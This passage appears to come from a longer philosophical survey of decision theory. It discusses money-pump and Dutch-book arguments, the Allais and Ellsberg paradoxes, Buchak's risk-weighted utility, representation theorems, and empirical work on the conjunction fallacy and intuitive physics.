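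Let A be a job in law, A-minus the same job with 1,000 euros a year less, and B a place in an orchestra. The person prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between A and B and another between A-minus and B. They hold an offer of A and face two choices:

1. Keep A, or exchange it for B.
2. After exchanging it, keep B, or exchange it for A-minus.

The person doesn't prefer A to B, so they may exchange A for B. They don't prefer B to A-minus either, so they may then exchange B for A-minus. They can therefore end up with A-minus when they could have kept A, without ever acting against a preference.

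Still, they could just as well have stopped at B, and a trader who hoped to profit might only have swapped one job for another. Gustafsson thinks a rational person would keep A as a precaution, because giving it up can't lead to anything they prefer to A and might lead to A-minus. In a longer series of offers, this caution works against them. Let A-double-minus be the law job with 2,000 euros less and B-minus the orchestra place with 1,000 euros less. Suppose the person also has a gap between each version of the law job and each version of the orchestra place. They start with A and can exchange it for A-minus, A-double-minus, B or B-minus, offered in that order. Accepting any offer ends the series.

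At the last offer the person might choose either A or B-minus, so a cautious person would take B at the third offer to avoid the risk of B-minus. At the second offer they might choose either A-double-minus or B, so they would take A-minus at the first offer to avoid the risk of A-double-minus. This time, because of their caution, they end up with a worse version of a job they could have kept by refusing every offer.

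In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who disputes the prediction that advanced AI systems must become coherent, proposed a simple way for an agent to avoid these losses. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the two-step case, an agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A-minus. In the longer series, an agent that has refused A-minus will refuse A-double-minus, and one that has refused B will refuse B-minus. The agent ends up with A or B, and since it knows this in advance, it has no reason to pay for protection.

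If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, the policy never makes it act against a preference. To do so, the policy would have to forbid some option X, because the agent has turned down something better, D, and leave only an option Y that is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than D. An agent that looked ahead would not have turned down D when both X and Y were worse.

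In reply to a very similar proposal, Gustafsson argues that a rational agent should consider only the options still open to it. At the last offer in the longer series, the agent has no preference between A and B-minus. The only reason to refuse B-minus is that the agent could have had B, which is no longer available. Refusing it for that reason looks like the sunk cost fallacy. Gustafsson argues that if taking B-minus would not be irrational, the agent should guard against taking it, even if the agent is certain that it would choose A.

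That would be a good objection to a policy that overrode the agent's preferences, but this one only settles choices that the preferences leave open. The agent has to settle those somehow, and if it may toss a coin, it is hard to see why it can't consult its past choices, or why it should pay to prevent something it knows it won't do. A critic might say that the policy just completes the agent's preferences, since an agent that has exchanged A for B now acts as if it preferred B to A-minus. But the same agent could choose A-minus over B if nobody had ever offered it A, which an agent that really preferred B would not do. The pump therefore gives only weak support to completeness.

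### What depends on completeness

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump argument covers only cycles of strict preference, whereas transitivity forbids much more. Suppose a coffee drinker cares only about taste and can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity but contain no cycle of strict preference.

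Gustafsson extends the argument to such cases with gambles. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn decides how many lumps the drinker gets:

| Gamble | Red ball | White ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble is better than the second if the ball is red, and the drinker is indifferent between them if it isn't, so by a principle of dominance the drinker should prefer the first. For similar reasons they should prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, so the earlier money pump applies. This argument needs an extra premise about gambles, which Gustafsson admits may seem to assume part of independence.

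The method works only if the drinker can compare all the options. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but cannot compare A and C, also violates transitivity. The gambles produce no cycle in this case, so Gustafsson needs completeness to rule the preferences out. Completeness is also needed to rule out preferring A to B while being unable to compare two lotteries that add the same chance of C to each. It is therefore a premise of the arguments for full transitivity, for the version of independence that expected utility needs, and for continuity.

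Thornley concludes that if the case for completeness fails, money pumps establish none of the other axioms either. This is right about the full axioms, but some money pumps still work against particular violations of them. Gustafsson's arguments against cyclic preferences and against the most familiar violations of independence don't assume completeness.

### Independence and the Allais choices

Someone might prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair is a two-in-three chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. By independence, the preference should stay the same.

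Suppose this person's one-in-three chance of $3 million comes from a two-stage lottery. They have a two-in-three chance of reaching the second stage, which gives them an even chance of the money. If they get there, a trader will offer them a sure $1 million for their ticket. They know they would accept, so their ticket now amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the original one-in-three chance of $3 million. They will therefore pay a small fee at the start to prevent the offer, even though they could keep their original chance for free by refusing the trade.

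The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, a lottery has 100 tickets, numbered and equally likely to win, and the options pay as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
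| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million, but prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No utilities fit both preferences. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of the three amounts in millions. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5).

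Preferring L4 to L3 requires

0.90 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and so 0.01 u(0) + 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1).

These contradict each other. The sure-thing principle also rules out the combination, because the options in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and in the same way in both pairs.

Buchak thinks the combination can be rational. Expected utility theory lets people decide how much they value each outcome, but then requires them to weight every possible gain by its probability. Buchak argues that people may also decide how much a chance of doing better is worth to them compared with a guaranteed minimum. In Buchak's theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For three outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, the value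 of a gamble is

u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are not certain. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three amounts, L1 is worth 1, and L2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. L3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and L4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. The cautious person therefore chooses L1 and L4, which are the Allais choices. Someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would choose L2 and L4.

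Defenders of expected utility can try describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than simply getting nothing, because of the regret. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theory can easily accommodate people who care about risk or regret. This fuller description may be right for many people who make the Allais choices. But if anything could count as part of an outcome, the theory would rule out no preferences, so Gustafsson distinguishes outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference. Redescribing the outcomes also doesn't answer Buchak, whose agent can value the money in the same way in all four options.

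Gustafsson's money pump applies to that agent directly. Suppose the agent holds a coupon that gives L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $20. The agent would accept either offer if their preferences are strong enough to outweigh the fee. Before the toss, the coupon therefore amounts to an even chance of L4 or L1, less $20. Apart from the fee, this gives the same chances as the original coupon: 5 percent for $5 million, 50 percent for $1 million and 45 percent for nothing. If the trader offers to stay away for $10, the agent will pay, since losing $10 is better than losing $20, even though they could have kept the coupon and paid nothing. The argument uses only a weak dominance principle, which Buchak accepts, and it doesn't need completeness.

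A related argument concerns people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of red and black balls, one half red and the other with an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) shows that such people are vulnerable to money pumps even if their preferences are complete.

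Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and first tells the person betting only whether the colours match. If they match, a bet on red pays the same with either urn, so any preference for the known urn disappears. If they don't match, red from the known urn means black from the unknown one, and vice versa. A person who still preferred to bet on red from the known urn would then have to prefer betting on black from the unknown one. So whatever they learn, at least one of their two original preferences for the known urn will disappear or reverse. They can foresee this, and a trader can get them to pay to prevent it.

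### Continuity

Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for the first three axioms but not for continuity. Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. This violates continuity. If they hold a gamble that will almost certainly give them two bars but might kill them, they will pay a fixed fee to remove the risk, even if the risk is one in a trillion or smaller.

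They do get something for the fee, so they are not paying for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the chances. He finds this principle compelling, though perhaps less so than the one behind the other pumps, and grants that an infinite difference in preference might justify the payment. Some rules of choice satisfy the other three axioms and violate continuity, but never lead to a sure loss. One such rule always minimises the chance of the worst outcome, and uses the chance of the next worst only to break ties.

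### Sticking to a plan

A person who makes the Allais choices could avoid the pump by deciding at the start to keep the coupon and then refusing every offer. This strategy, which philosophers call resolute choice, would also protect the academic in the dean's office. Gustafsson objects that nobody has given a good account of how it works when the tempting offer arrives.

At the dean's last offer, the academic prefers C to A. If that preference already reflects everything they care about, including their plans, then refusing C means choosing what they want less. They might change their preferences when they make the plan, but then they have given up their cyclic preferences, which is what the money-pump argument is meant to show they should do. They might bind themselves to the plan, but that would be an extra option, which the original problem didn't include and the dean could charge for.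 Or they might care about keeping to a plan for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational once the reasons for making the plan no longer apply.

The economist Mark Machina has an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from one given without a toss. This explains her preference without appealing to lost options. The person with the coupon can't use this defence, because they care only about the money and how the chances of it are spread.

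The philosopher Johanna Thoma has questioned whether the argument can use two standards at once to judge that person. The first is whether they get what they most prefer among the options still open, and the second is whether they do well by the preferences they had at the start. After the toss these standards favour different choices, and Thoma argues that neither supports everything the money-pump argument assumes. Gustafsson answers that the standards never conflict for someone who maximises expected utility, so the conflict is the fault of the other person's preferences. This is an advantage of expected utility, but someone who thinks their attitude to risk is reasonable could accept the conflict and judge their choices by the plan as a whole. Ruling that out requires the premise that only the options still open matter, which Buchak's defenders have some reason to reject.

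### The complete class theorem

People also defend expected utility with the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s and which involves no trades. A policy specifies what an agent will do after each observation it might make. One policy dominates another if it does better in at least one state of the world and worse in none. In one version of the theorem, there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may also choose between policies at random. Under these conditions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every state a positive probability.

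For example, suppose a commuter must choose between an umbrella, a thin raincoat and neither without seeing a forecast. The umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, the raincoat has 3 and 6, and taking neither has 0 and 10. Tossing a coin between the umbrella and taking neither gives an average utility of 4 in the rain and 7 in the dry, which beats the raincoat in both. The raincoat also never maximises expected utility, because it does at least as well as the umbrella only if the probability of rain is 2/7 or less, and at least as well as taking neither only if that probability is 4/7 or more.

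The theorem assumes that each outcome already has a utility, so the agent's preferences among outcomes must be complete and transitive. It therefore doesn't apply to someone who neither prefers one of law and the clarinet to the other nor is indifferent between them. It also assumes that a coin toss between two policies is worth the average of their utilities, which Buchak's cautious agent would reject. Using the theorem against either of them would therefore beg the question. The theorem does show that, for an agent who already maximises expected utility when the chances are known, avoiding dominated policies amounts to acting on some set of probabilities. These probabilities need not be sensible. A commuter in a desert who carries an umbrella every day, as if rain were almost certain, is not following a dominated policy.

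## The case that coherence is not enough for rational belief or desire

The commuter with an umbrella in the desert satisfies the axioms, and much stranger people can too. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.99 that an evil demon is producing all his experiences, and 0.01 that the world is roughly as it seems. He would also let a city burn down to save his finger from a scratch, because he gives the scratch a utility of −1 and the fire a utility of 0. His other credences and preferences are consistent with these. Neither a Dutch book nor a money pump could exploit him.

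Most people would call him irrational anyway. If they are right, coherence is not enough for rationality. Some philosophers go further and doubt that coherence matters in itself, or that coherent preferences reveal much about what a person believes and wants.

### The demon and the scratched finger

Strict subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is rational. They can say that the man is almost certainly wrong about the demon. They deny only that he has reasoned badly, and they can fairly ask a critic to identify the faulty step. Experience won't correct him, because the demon would produce the same experiences as the real world, so conditionalization leaves the odds at 99 to 1. Hájek and Lin (2017), in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?*, point out that a popular extra condition, regularity, makes matters worse. It allows a credence of zero only in impossibilities, so everyone must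 take the demon at least slightly seriously.

Objective Bayesians restrict priors further. Many accept the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. This rules out a credence of 0.99 that an unfamiliar die will land on six. It helps less against the demon hypothesis, because dividing credence equally between the demon and the ordinary world would still give the demon a credence of 0.5. Hájek and Lin have seen no good case that such principles can defeat this kind of scepticism. An objective Bayesian could add that the demon hypothesis deserves a low prior because it is needlessly complicated, but that is a claim about plausibility that the probability axioms do not support.

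The burning city is a version of an example from David Hume, who said that someone could prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger without going against reason. Humeans about desire hold that a desire is irrational only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with other desires. The man knows what a fire does to people and doesn't care, so a Humean may call him monstrous but not irrational.

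Derek Parfit argued against Humeans with the case of someone who cares about all his future pains except those on a Tuesday. This person would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt just as much as on any other day. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. A Humean could answer that the person will want to be rid of the agony once Tuesday comes, so his preferences on Monday conflict with his preferences on Tuesday, which is a kind of incoherence. But that answer doesn't work for Hume's example of a man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, because that man's preferences never change.

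A person can combine these positions. For example, they might think that evidence settles which credences are rational, because beliefs can be true or false, but that nothing comparable settles which basic desires are rational.

### Kolodny's challenge

Even if coherence is not sufficient for rationality, it might still be a requirement. Niko Kolodny questioned this in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) by asking what reason anyone has to be coherent. *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles* (Daoust 2023) illustrates the issue with Luke, who knows that there is a terrifying flock of turkeys on Quincy Street but believes that the street is safe. If he also believes that the street is unsafe, his beliefs contradict each other. But his evidence already gives him a decisive reason to stop believing that the street is safe, and doing so removes the contradiction, so a separate duty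 to be coherent seems to add nothing.

Consistency may be only a by-product of believing as one should. Daoust (2020) sets out several explanations of this kind. For example, if people ought to believe all and only truths, then the beliefs they ought to have are consistent, because truths cannot contradict one another.

Kolodny has three further worries. The first is that a coherent person can be completely wrong, as the man with the demon probably is, so coherence does not seem valuable in itself. The second is that a requirement of coherence could oblige someone to hold a belief because of a mistake. Suppose a forager misreads a field guide and thinks the evidence is decisive that a mushroom is a paddy straw. If rationality requires the forager to believe this conclusion, it requires a belief that the evidence counts against. Many philosophers avoid this result by saying that rationality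 forbids only the combination of thinking the evidence decisive and not believing the conclusion. The forager can then comply by checking the guide again and no longer thinking the evidence is decisive.

Kolodny's remaining worry is about how people make up their minds. A forager with decisive evidence that a mushroom is a paddy straw can believe it is one on that evidence. The thought that it would be incoherent not to believe this adds no further support for it, and a forager who treated that thought as a second reason would be counting the same evidence twice.

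Alex Worsnip has given the best-developed reply. He agrees that coherence is not one more reason to weigh, but holds that people should leave incoherent combinations off their list of options before they weigh reasons. In Daoust's example, someone planning a day considers going to the park or staying away, but never both. Similarly, a commuter forming credences in rain and no rain should use the forecast to choose among pairs such as 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.7 and 0.3, without ever considering 0.6 and 0.6.

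This reply is most convincing when the reasons leave some freedom. Suppose a vague forecast permits any credence in rain from 0.55 to 0.65 and any credence in no rain from 0.35 to 0.45. A commuter could then have credences of 0.65 and 0.45, each of which the forecast permits, though they add up to 1.1. Kolodny's defenders might say that the forecast permits only pairs of credences that add up to 1, but they would then have to explain why, and the obvious explanation is that other pairs are incoherent. The same problem arises for preferences. Someone with good reasons for each of three careers might reasonably prefer any one of them to any other, but it doesn't follow that they may prefer law to music, music to medicine and medicine to law all at once.

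Evidence and coherence may also be harder to separate than Kolodny's challenge assumes. Daoust borrows an analogy from the philosopher Susan Haack, who compared justified beliefs to the entries in a crossword. A solver's reasons for an answer include its clue and the letters it shares with crossing answers. If beliefs are like this, a belief's fit with other beliefs is part of the evidence for it.

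Worsnip also proposes a general test for incoherence. Roughly, a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by the nature of those attitudes, anyone fully aware of holding them all is disposed to give up at least one. Luke's contradictory beliefs are clearly incoherent by this test, since it is difficult even to imagine someone calmly holding both. The Allais choices, which violate expected utility theory's independence axiom, are a less clear case. Savage made them at first and changed his mind after thinking about them, but Buchak's cautious agent can make them, see exactly how they violate independence, and feel no pressure to revise. Worsnip's defence therefore supports consistency in belief much more clearly than it supports the whole of expected utility theory.

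Even where coherence is a requirement, it may be a weak one. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) object to the usual assumption that attitudes are coherent whenever they are not incoherent. A belief that Lima is in Peru and an intention to buy milk don't conflict, but they don't support each other either. Risberg and Fogal think attitudes are positively coherent only if some of them support others. The probability axioms require only that credences don't conflict, which is one reason a person can satisfy them and still have beliefs that make little sense.

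### What preferences reveal about beliefs and desires

We stipulated the strange credences and desires of the man with the demon. In real life an observer would have to infer them, and representation theorems seem to show how, since they derive credences and utilities from preferences that satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that being able to describe someone in a certain way doesn't make the description true. For example, we can describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, because it behaves like one, but the description is false.

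In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Applying a representation theorem to his preferences would wrongly attribute his old credences and utilities to him. Such a mind may be impossible, but that would be a discovery about minds, and no representation theorem proves it.

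A related problem, which the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised, is that the same preferences fit more than one set of credences. Before the spore print, the forager's credences of 0.8 in "paddy straw" and 0.2 in "death cap", with utilities of 1 and −100, gave eating the mushroom an expected utility of −19.2. Now describe the forager as having credences of 0.64 and 0.04, the squares of the original numbers, and as weighting each utility by the square root of the credence. The value of eating is then

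√0.64 × 1 + √0.04 × (−100) = 0.8 − 20 = −19.2.

The two descriptions agree about every other option too, so we could not tell them apart from the agent's choices. But 0.64 and 0.04 add up to 0.68 instead of 1, which violates the probability axioms. Meacham and Weisberg replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.8 into 3 and 0.2 into −0.75. The theorems prove only that exactly one set of *coherent* credences fits the preferences when the agent combines credences with utilities in the standard way.

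Zynda responded by giving up some realism about credences. On his view, the only real features of a person's credences are those that every adequate description shares. It may be a fact that the forager thinks "paddy straw" more likely than "death cap", but not that the forager thinks it four times as likely. People could use coherent numbers for convenience, much as they choose a temperature scale.

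Meacham and Weisberg think that reducing credences to a mere ordering of propositions from less to more likely discards too much. Anyone would choose at once to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between a bet that Bush is an alien and a bet that Dick Cheney is one takes more thought, presumably because the two credences are so close. An ordering can't explain this difference. It also leaves no way to say that one person is more confident of something than another.

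Another way to close the gap is by definition. The philosopher Patrick Maher treats credences and utilities as devices for interpreting a person's preferences. If coherent credences and the standard rule fit the preferences perfectly, those are the person's credences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theory then can't serve as a norm. If people have credences and utilities only when they maximise expected utility, nobody who has them can fail to maximise it, and it is pointless to say that they should.

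Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, adds that credences do much more than guide choices. Someone's fear grows with their confidence that a stranger is in the house, and patients who are confident they have taken an effective medicine often improve even if it was a placebo. An athlete with little confidence may perform badly without choosing to. If credences have all these effects, there is no good reason to define them only by their effect on choices. Christensen can also imagine a being that forms more and less confident views of the world but has no preferences.

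Christensen therefore replaces the definition with the norm that a rational person would rather stake a prize on the more probable of two propositions. He tries to derive probabilism from this norm and the usual axioms for preferences. But a forager with credences of 0.64 and 0.04 for the two kinds of mushroom would satisfy the norm as well as one with 0.8 and 0.2, because both pairs put the mushrooms in the same order. As Meacham and Weisberg point out, the argument does not rule out incoherent credences that keep the same order as coherent ones.

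Christensen's version of the Dutch book argument avoids this objection because it concerns which prices a credence justifies, not only which bets a person should prefer. Christensen treats a guaranteed loss by an agent who values only money as a symptom of a fault in that agent's credences. A person who never bets, or who has no preferences at all, could have the same fault without the loss.

The diagnosis seems right for someone who has credences of 0.64 and 0.04. But it assumes that a credence of 0.64 justifies a price of 0.64. On the alternative description of the forager, a credence of 0.64 goes with a price of 0.80, and the forager's prices are coherent. So probabilists have to say what, other than the bets it leads to, makes a credence 0.64 rather than 0.80. Joyce's accuracy argument suggests one answer, because it compares credences with the truth and doesn't rely on preferences. Easwaran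 (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with credences that are rational on grounds of accuracy and derives a norm for preferences from them, reversing the usual order.

The same gap exists for utilities. In another of Meacham and Weisberg's examples, Jones pours a glass of old single malt down the sink, even though drinking it would maximise his expected utility. He has broken no axiom if his preferences as a whole match those of some possible puritan, although he has thrown away what he most wanted.

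### How any behaviour can maximise utility

If an observer may attribute any desires to Jones, it is hard to see what behaviour could count against expected utility theory. Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who will drive across town to buy groceries for $40 instead of $50, but won't make the same trip to buy a computer for $2,285 instead of $2,295. Suppose that each dollar has a utility of 1 and that the drive reduces utility by c. Driving for the groceries maximises utility only if c is at most 10, and refusing to drive for the computer maximises utility only if c is at least 10. Both choices therefore maximise utility only if c is exactly 10, in which case the shopper should be indifferent to both trips. A shopper who strongly favours one trip and strongly opposes the other is not maximising utility.

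The shopper's two choices can both maximise utility if the outcomes include the pleasure of a bargain. Suppose a saving of 20 percent adds a utility of 5, a saving of less than half a percent adds nothing, and the drive has a utility of −12. The trip for groceries then has a utility of 10 + 5 − 12 = 3, and the trip for the computer has a utility of 10 + 0 − 12 = −2. This explanation may be true of some shoppers. But an observer could also explain a shopper who drives across town only on days beginning with T by adding a pleasure in such days, and could explain any other habit the same way. Utility would then be, in Meacham and Weisberg's words, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

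In a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a way to describe any behavior as maximizing utility. Each whole history of what happens and what the agent does counts as a separate outcome. A history has a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would in fact take at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible utility whatever it does. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches. The method also works for the academic who pays the dean $60 to end up with the original contract.

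The theory rules something out only if there are limits on what counts as a different outcome. John Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, since staying at home would then be cowardly. This looks like a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome and staying at home after turning down the Alps is another. His ranking, from best to worst, is then:

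1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. climbing in the Alps
4. staying at home after turning down the Alps.

This ranking is transitive, but only if Maurice prefers the first outcome to the last. He could never show this preference by choosing between them, because they differ in which trip he was offered instead. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences are then coherent if it is reasonable to care about cowardice. Otherwise, he has to treat the two ways of staying at home as the same outcome, which makes his preferences cyclic.

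Gustafsson's money-pump arguments rely on the same restriction. It gives the axioms content, but it also creates a problem for Humeans, as Broome himself stressed. To find out whether someone's preferences are coherent, we first have to judge which differences are worth caring about, and Humeans say reason cannot make that kind of judgement. A Humean who wants to condemn circular preferences therefore needs some other restriction.

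Economists often stipulate what the outcomes are, for example sums of money. The theory then makes predictions that can fail, as they do when people make the Allais choices for money. A Humean might instead count only the differences that the person cares about. Suppose the academic cares only about the contract and the money. If all three swaps maximised utility, contract C with $20 less would have to be better than A, B with $40 less better than that, and A with $60 less better still. The academic would then prefer A with $60 less to A alone. Nobody who wants money has that preference, so no utility function over contracts and money can make sense of the three swaps.

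But the academic's choices can't show that the contract and the money are all that matter to them, because Shah's recipe fits the same choices. An observer would need other evidence, such as what the academic says, regrets or hopes for. That evidence is relevant only if desires, like Christensen's credences, are real states of mind with effects beyond the choices they help to explain.

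## The case for the axioms as a standard for studying limited reasoners

A standard can be useful to a researcher even if the people under study have no duty to meet it. This matters for the axioms of probability and expected utility because nobody could meet them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts of arithmetic that most adults are sure of, so a coherent person would be sure of it too. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does, or both can force a draw. Two perfectly coherent players who cared only about winning would also know which of these is true, so they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign before the first move.

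Both examples involve logical omniscience, the certainty of every logical truth that the axioms demand. They can't describe someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 but unsure whether 181 × 457 = 82,717, which is the position most people are in. (Logical induction, a more recent theory, allows changing credences in mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved.)

Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, discusses two logic students who each meet a logical truth they can't prove. One has a credence of 0.5 in it, and the other guesses and has a credence of 1. Staffel suggests that the guesser has the right credence without holding it rationally, while the cautious student has the wrong credence but has reasoned well. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, objects that this implies that everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those they could never work out even with unlimited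 time. Logical omniscience is therefore hard to defend as a demand on people. It does less harm as a simplification in a model, as long as the people being studied aren't struggling with difficult logic.

### Detecting mistakes

Outside games of chance, a researcher often has no correct probability to compare people's answers with, because people who know different things may reasonably disagree. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, got round this by testing how people's answers fit together. They used the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. It follows from the axioms in one line:

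Cr(A) = Cr(A and B) + Cr(A and not B),

and the last term is never negative. The rule doesn't depend on what anyone knows, and it also holds in several rival theories of belief.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known question describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They first asked 88 students at the University of British Columbia how closely Linda resembled the typical member of various groups. As expected, 85 percent ranked "active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", and ranked that above "bank teller". This ranking is reasonable, because a feminist bank teller does resemble Linda more than a typical bank teller does.

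Other participants ranked the same statements by probability, and most of them also put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. To make the comparison as plain as they could, Tversky and Kahneman then showed 142 students only those two statements and asked which was more probable. Of these students, 121 (85 percent) chose the feminist bank teller. According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 82 percent still made this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, when they rated each statement on a scale from 1 to 9.

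Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people answer a question about probability by judging resemblance, or by how easily examples come to mind. In another of their tests, students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, gave a median estimate of 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

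Critics have offered more charitable readings of the answers about Linda. The economist Colin Camerer suggested that people who see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But Tversky and Kahneman had already run a version in which one group ranked the conjunction and another ranked its two parts. Both groups also ranked the same five other statements. *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reports that the conjunction had a mean rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Nobody ranked both statements, so this test can't show that any one person was incoherent. But two similar groups of coherent people would be unlikely to differ in this direction.

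*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) points out that participants know little about Linda, while the experimenters might know more. A person who treats each statement as a report from someone who knows her could coherently find the detailed report more believable, because the detail is some evidence that the speaker is well informed. This may explain some of the answers, but those participants would be answering a different question from the one the experimenters asked.

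The size of the effect also depends heavily on the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the two-statement test with 361 students in California. Among students who answered alone, 58 percent made the mistake when there was no reward for a correct answer, and 33 percent did when there was a $4 reward. Among students who were offered the same reward and could discuss the question in groups of three, the figure was 10 percent. Leaving the word "single" out of Linda's description cut the rate for unrewarded individuals to 36 percent. An earlier study by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler found that over 80 percent of students erred when asked about the probability of a single event, but only 20 percent did when asked about relative frequencies.

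Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. Their results do show that 85 percent is a poor estimate of how often people would make such a mistake when it mattered. But discussion did not eliminate the error. Across both payment conditions, 45 percent of people answering alone were wrong. If anyone who saw the answer could always convince the other two, about 9 percent (0.45³) of people in groups of three would have been wrong, but 17 percent were.

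The dispute is only about how often people break the rule and why. Researchers can use the rule to identify the mistake, but they needed separate experiments on resemblance, wording and rewards to find out what causes it.

### Predicting people from the problem they face

Coherence can also help predict what people get right. A psychologist works out what problem a part of the mind has to solve and what information is available to it, calculates the best solution, and checks whether people's answers follow the same pattern. John Anderson called this method rational analysis. When the problem is to infer something from uncertain evidence, the best solution usually comes from Bayes' theorem.

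Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, discusses a well-known study from 2013 by Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum. A person looks at a tower of bricks, as in the game Jenga, and says whether it will stay up. Earlier psychologists had mostly emphasized people's misconceptions about physics. Battaglia and colleagues instead supposed that people have a roughly correct grasp of mechanics but see the bricks imprecisely. In their model, a judgement has three steps:

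1. The mind estimates where the bricks are and how heavy they are, allowing for errors in what it sees.
2. It picks one exact arrangement that fits those estimates and simulates what gravity would do to it.
3. It repeats this a few times, and its credence that the tower will fall is the proportion of simulations in which it does.

A model of this kind predicts mistakes as well as correct answers. If a tower is stable only because one brick sits in exactly the right place, small errors in estimating that brick's position will make the tower fall in many simulations, so the model predicts that people will wrongly expect it to fall.

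The simulations are far from exact physics. Battaglia and colleagues used a program that simplifies the motion of solid objects. They proposed that people run only "one or a few samples" for each judgement, and estimated that people's answers were consistent with three to seven samples per judgement.

### Adding the cost of thinking

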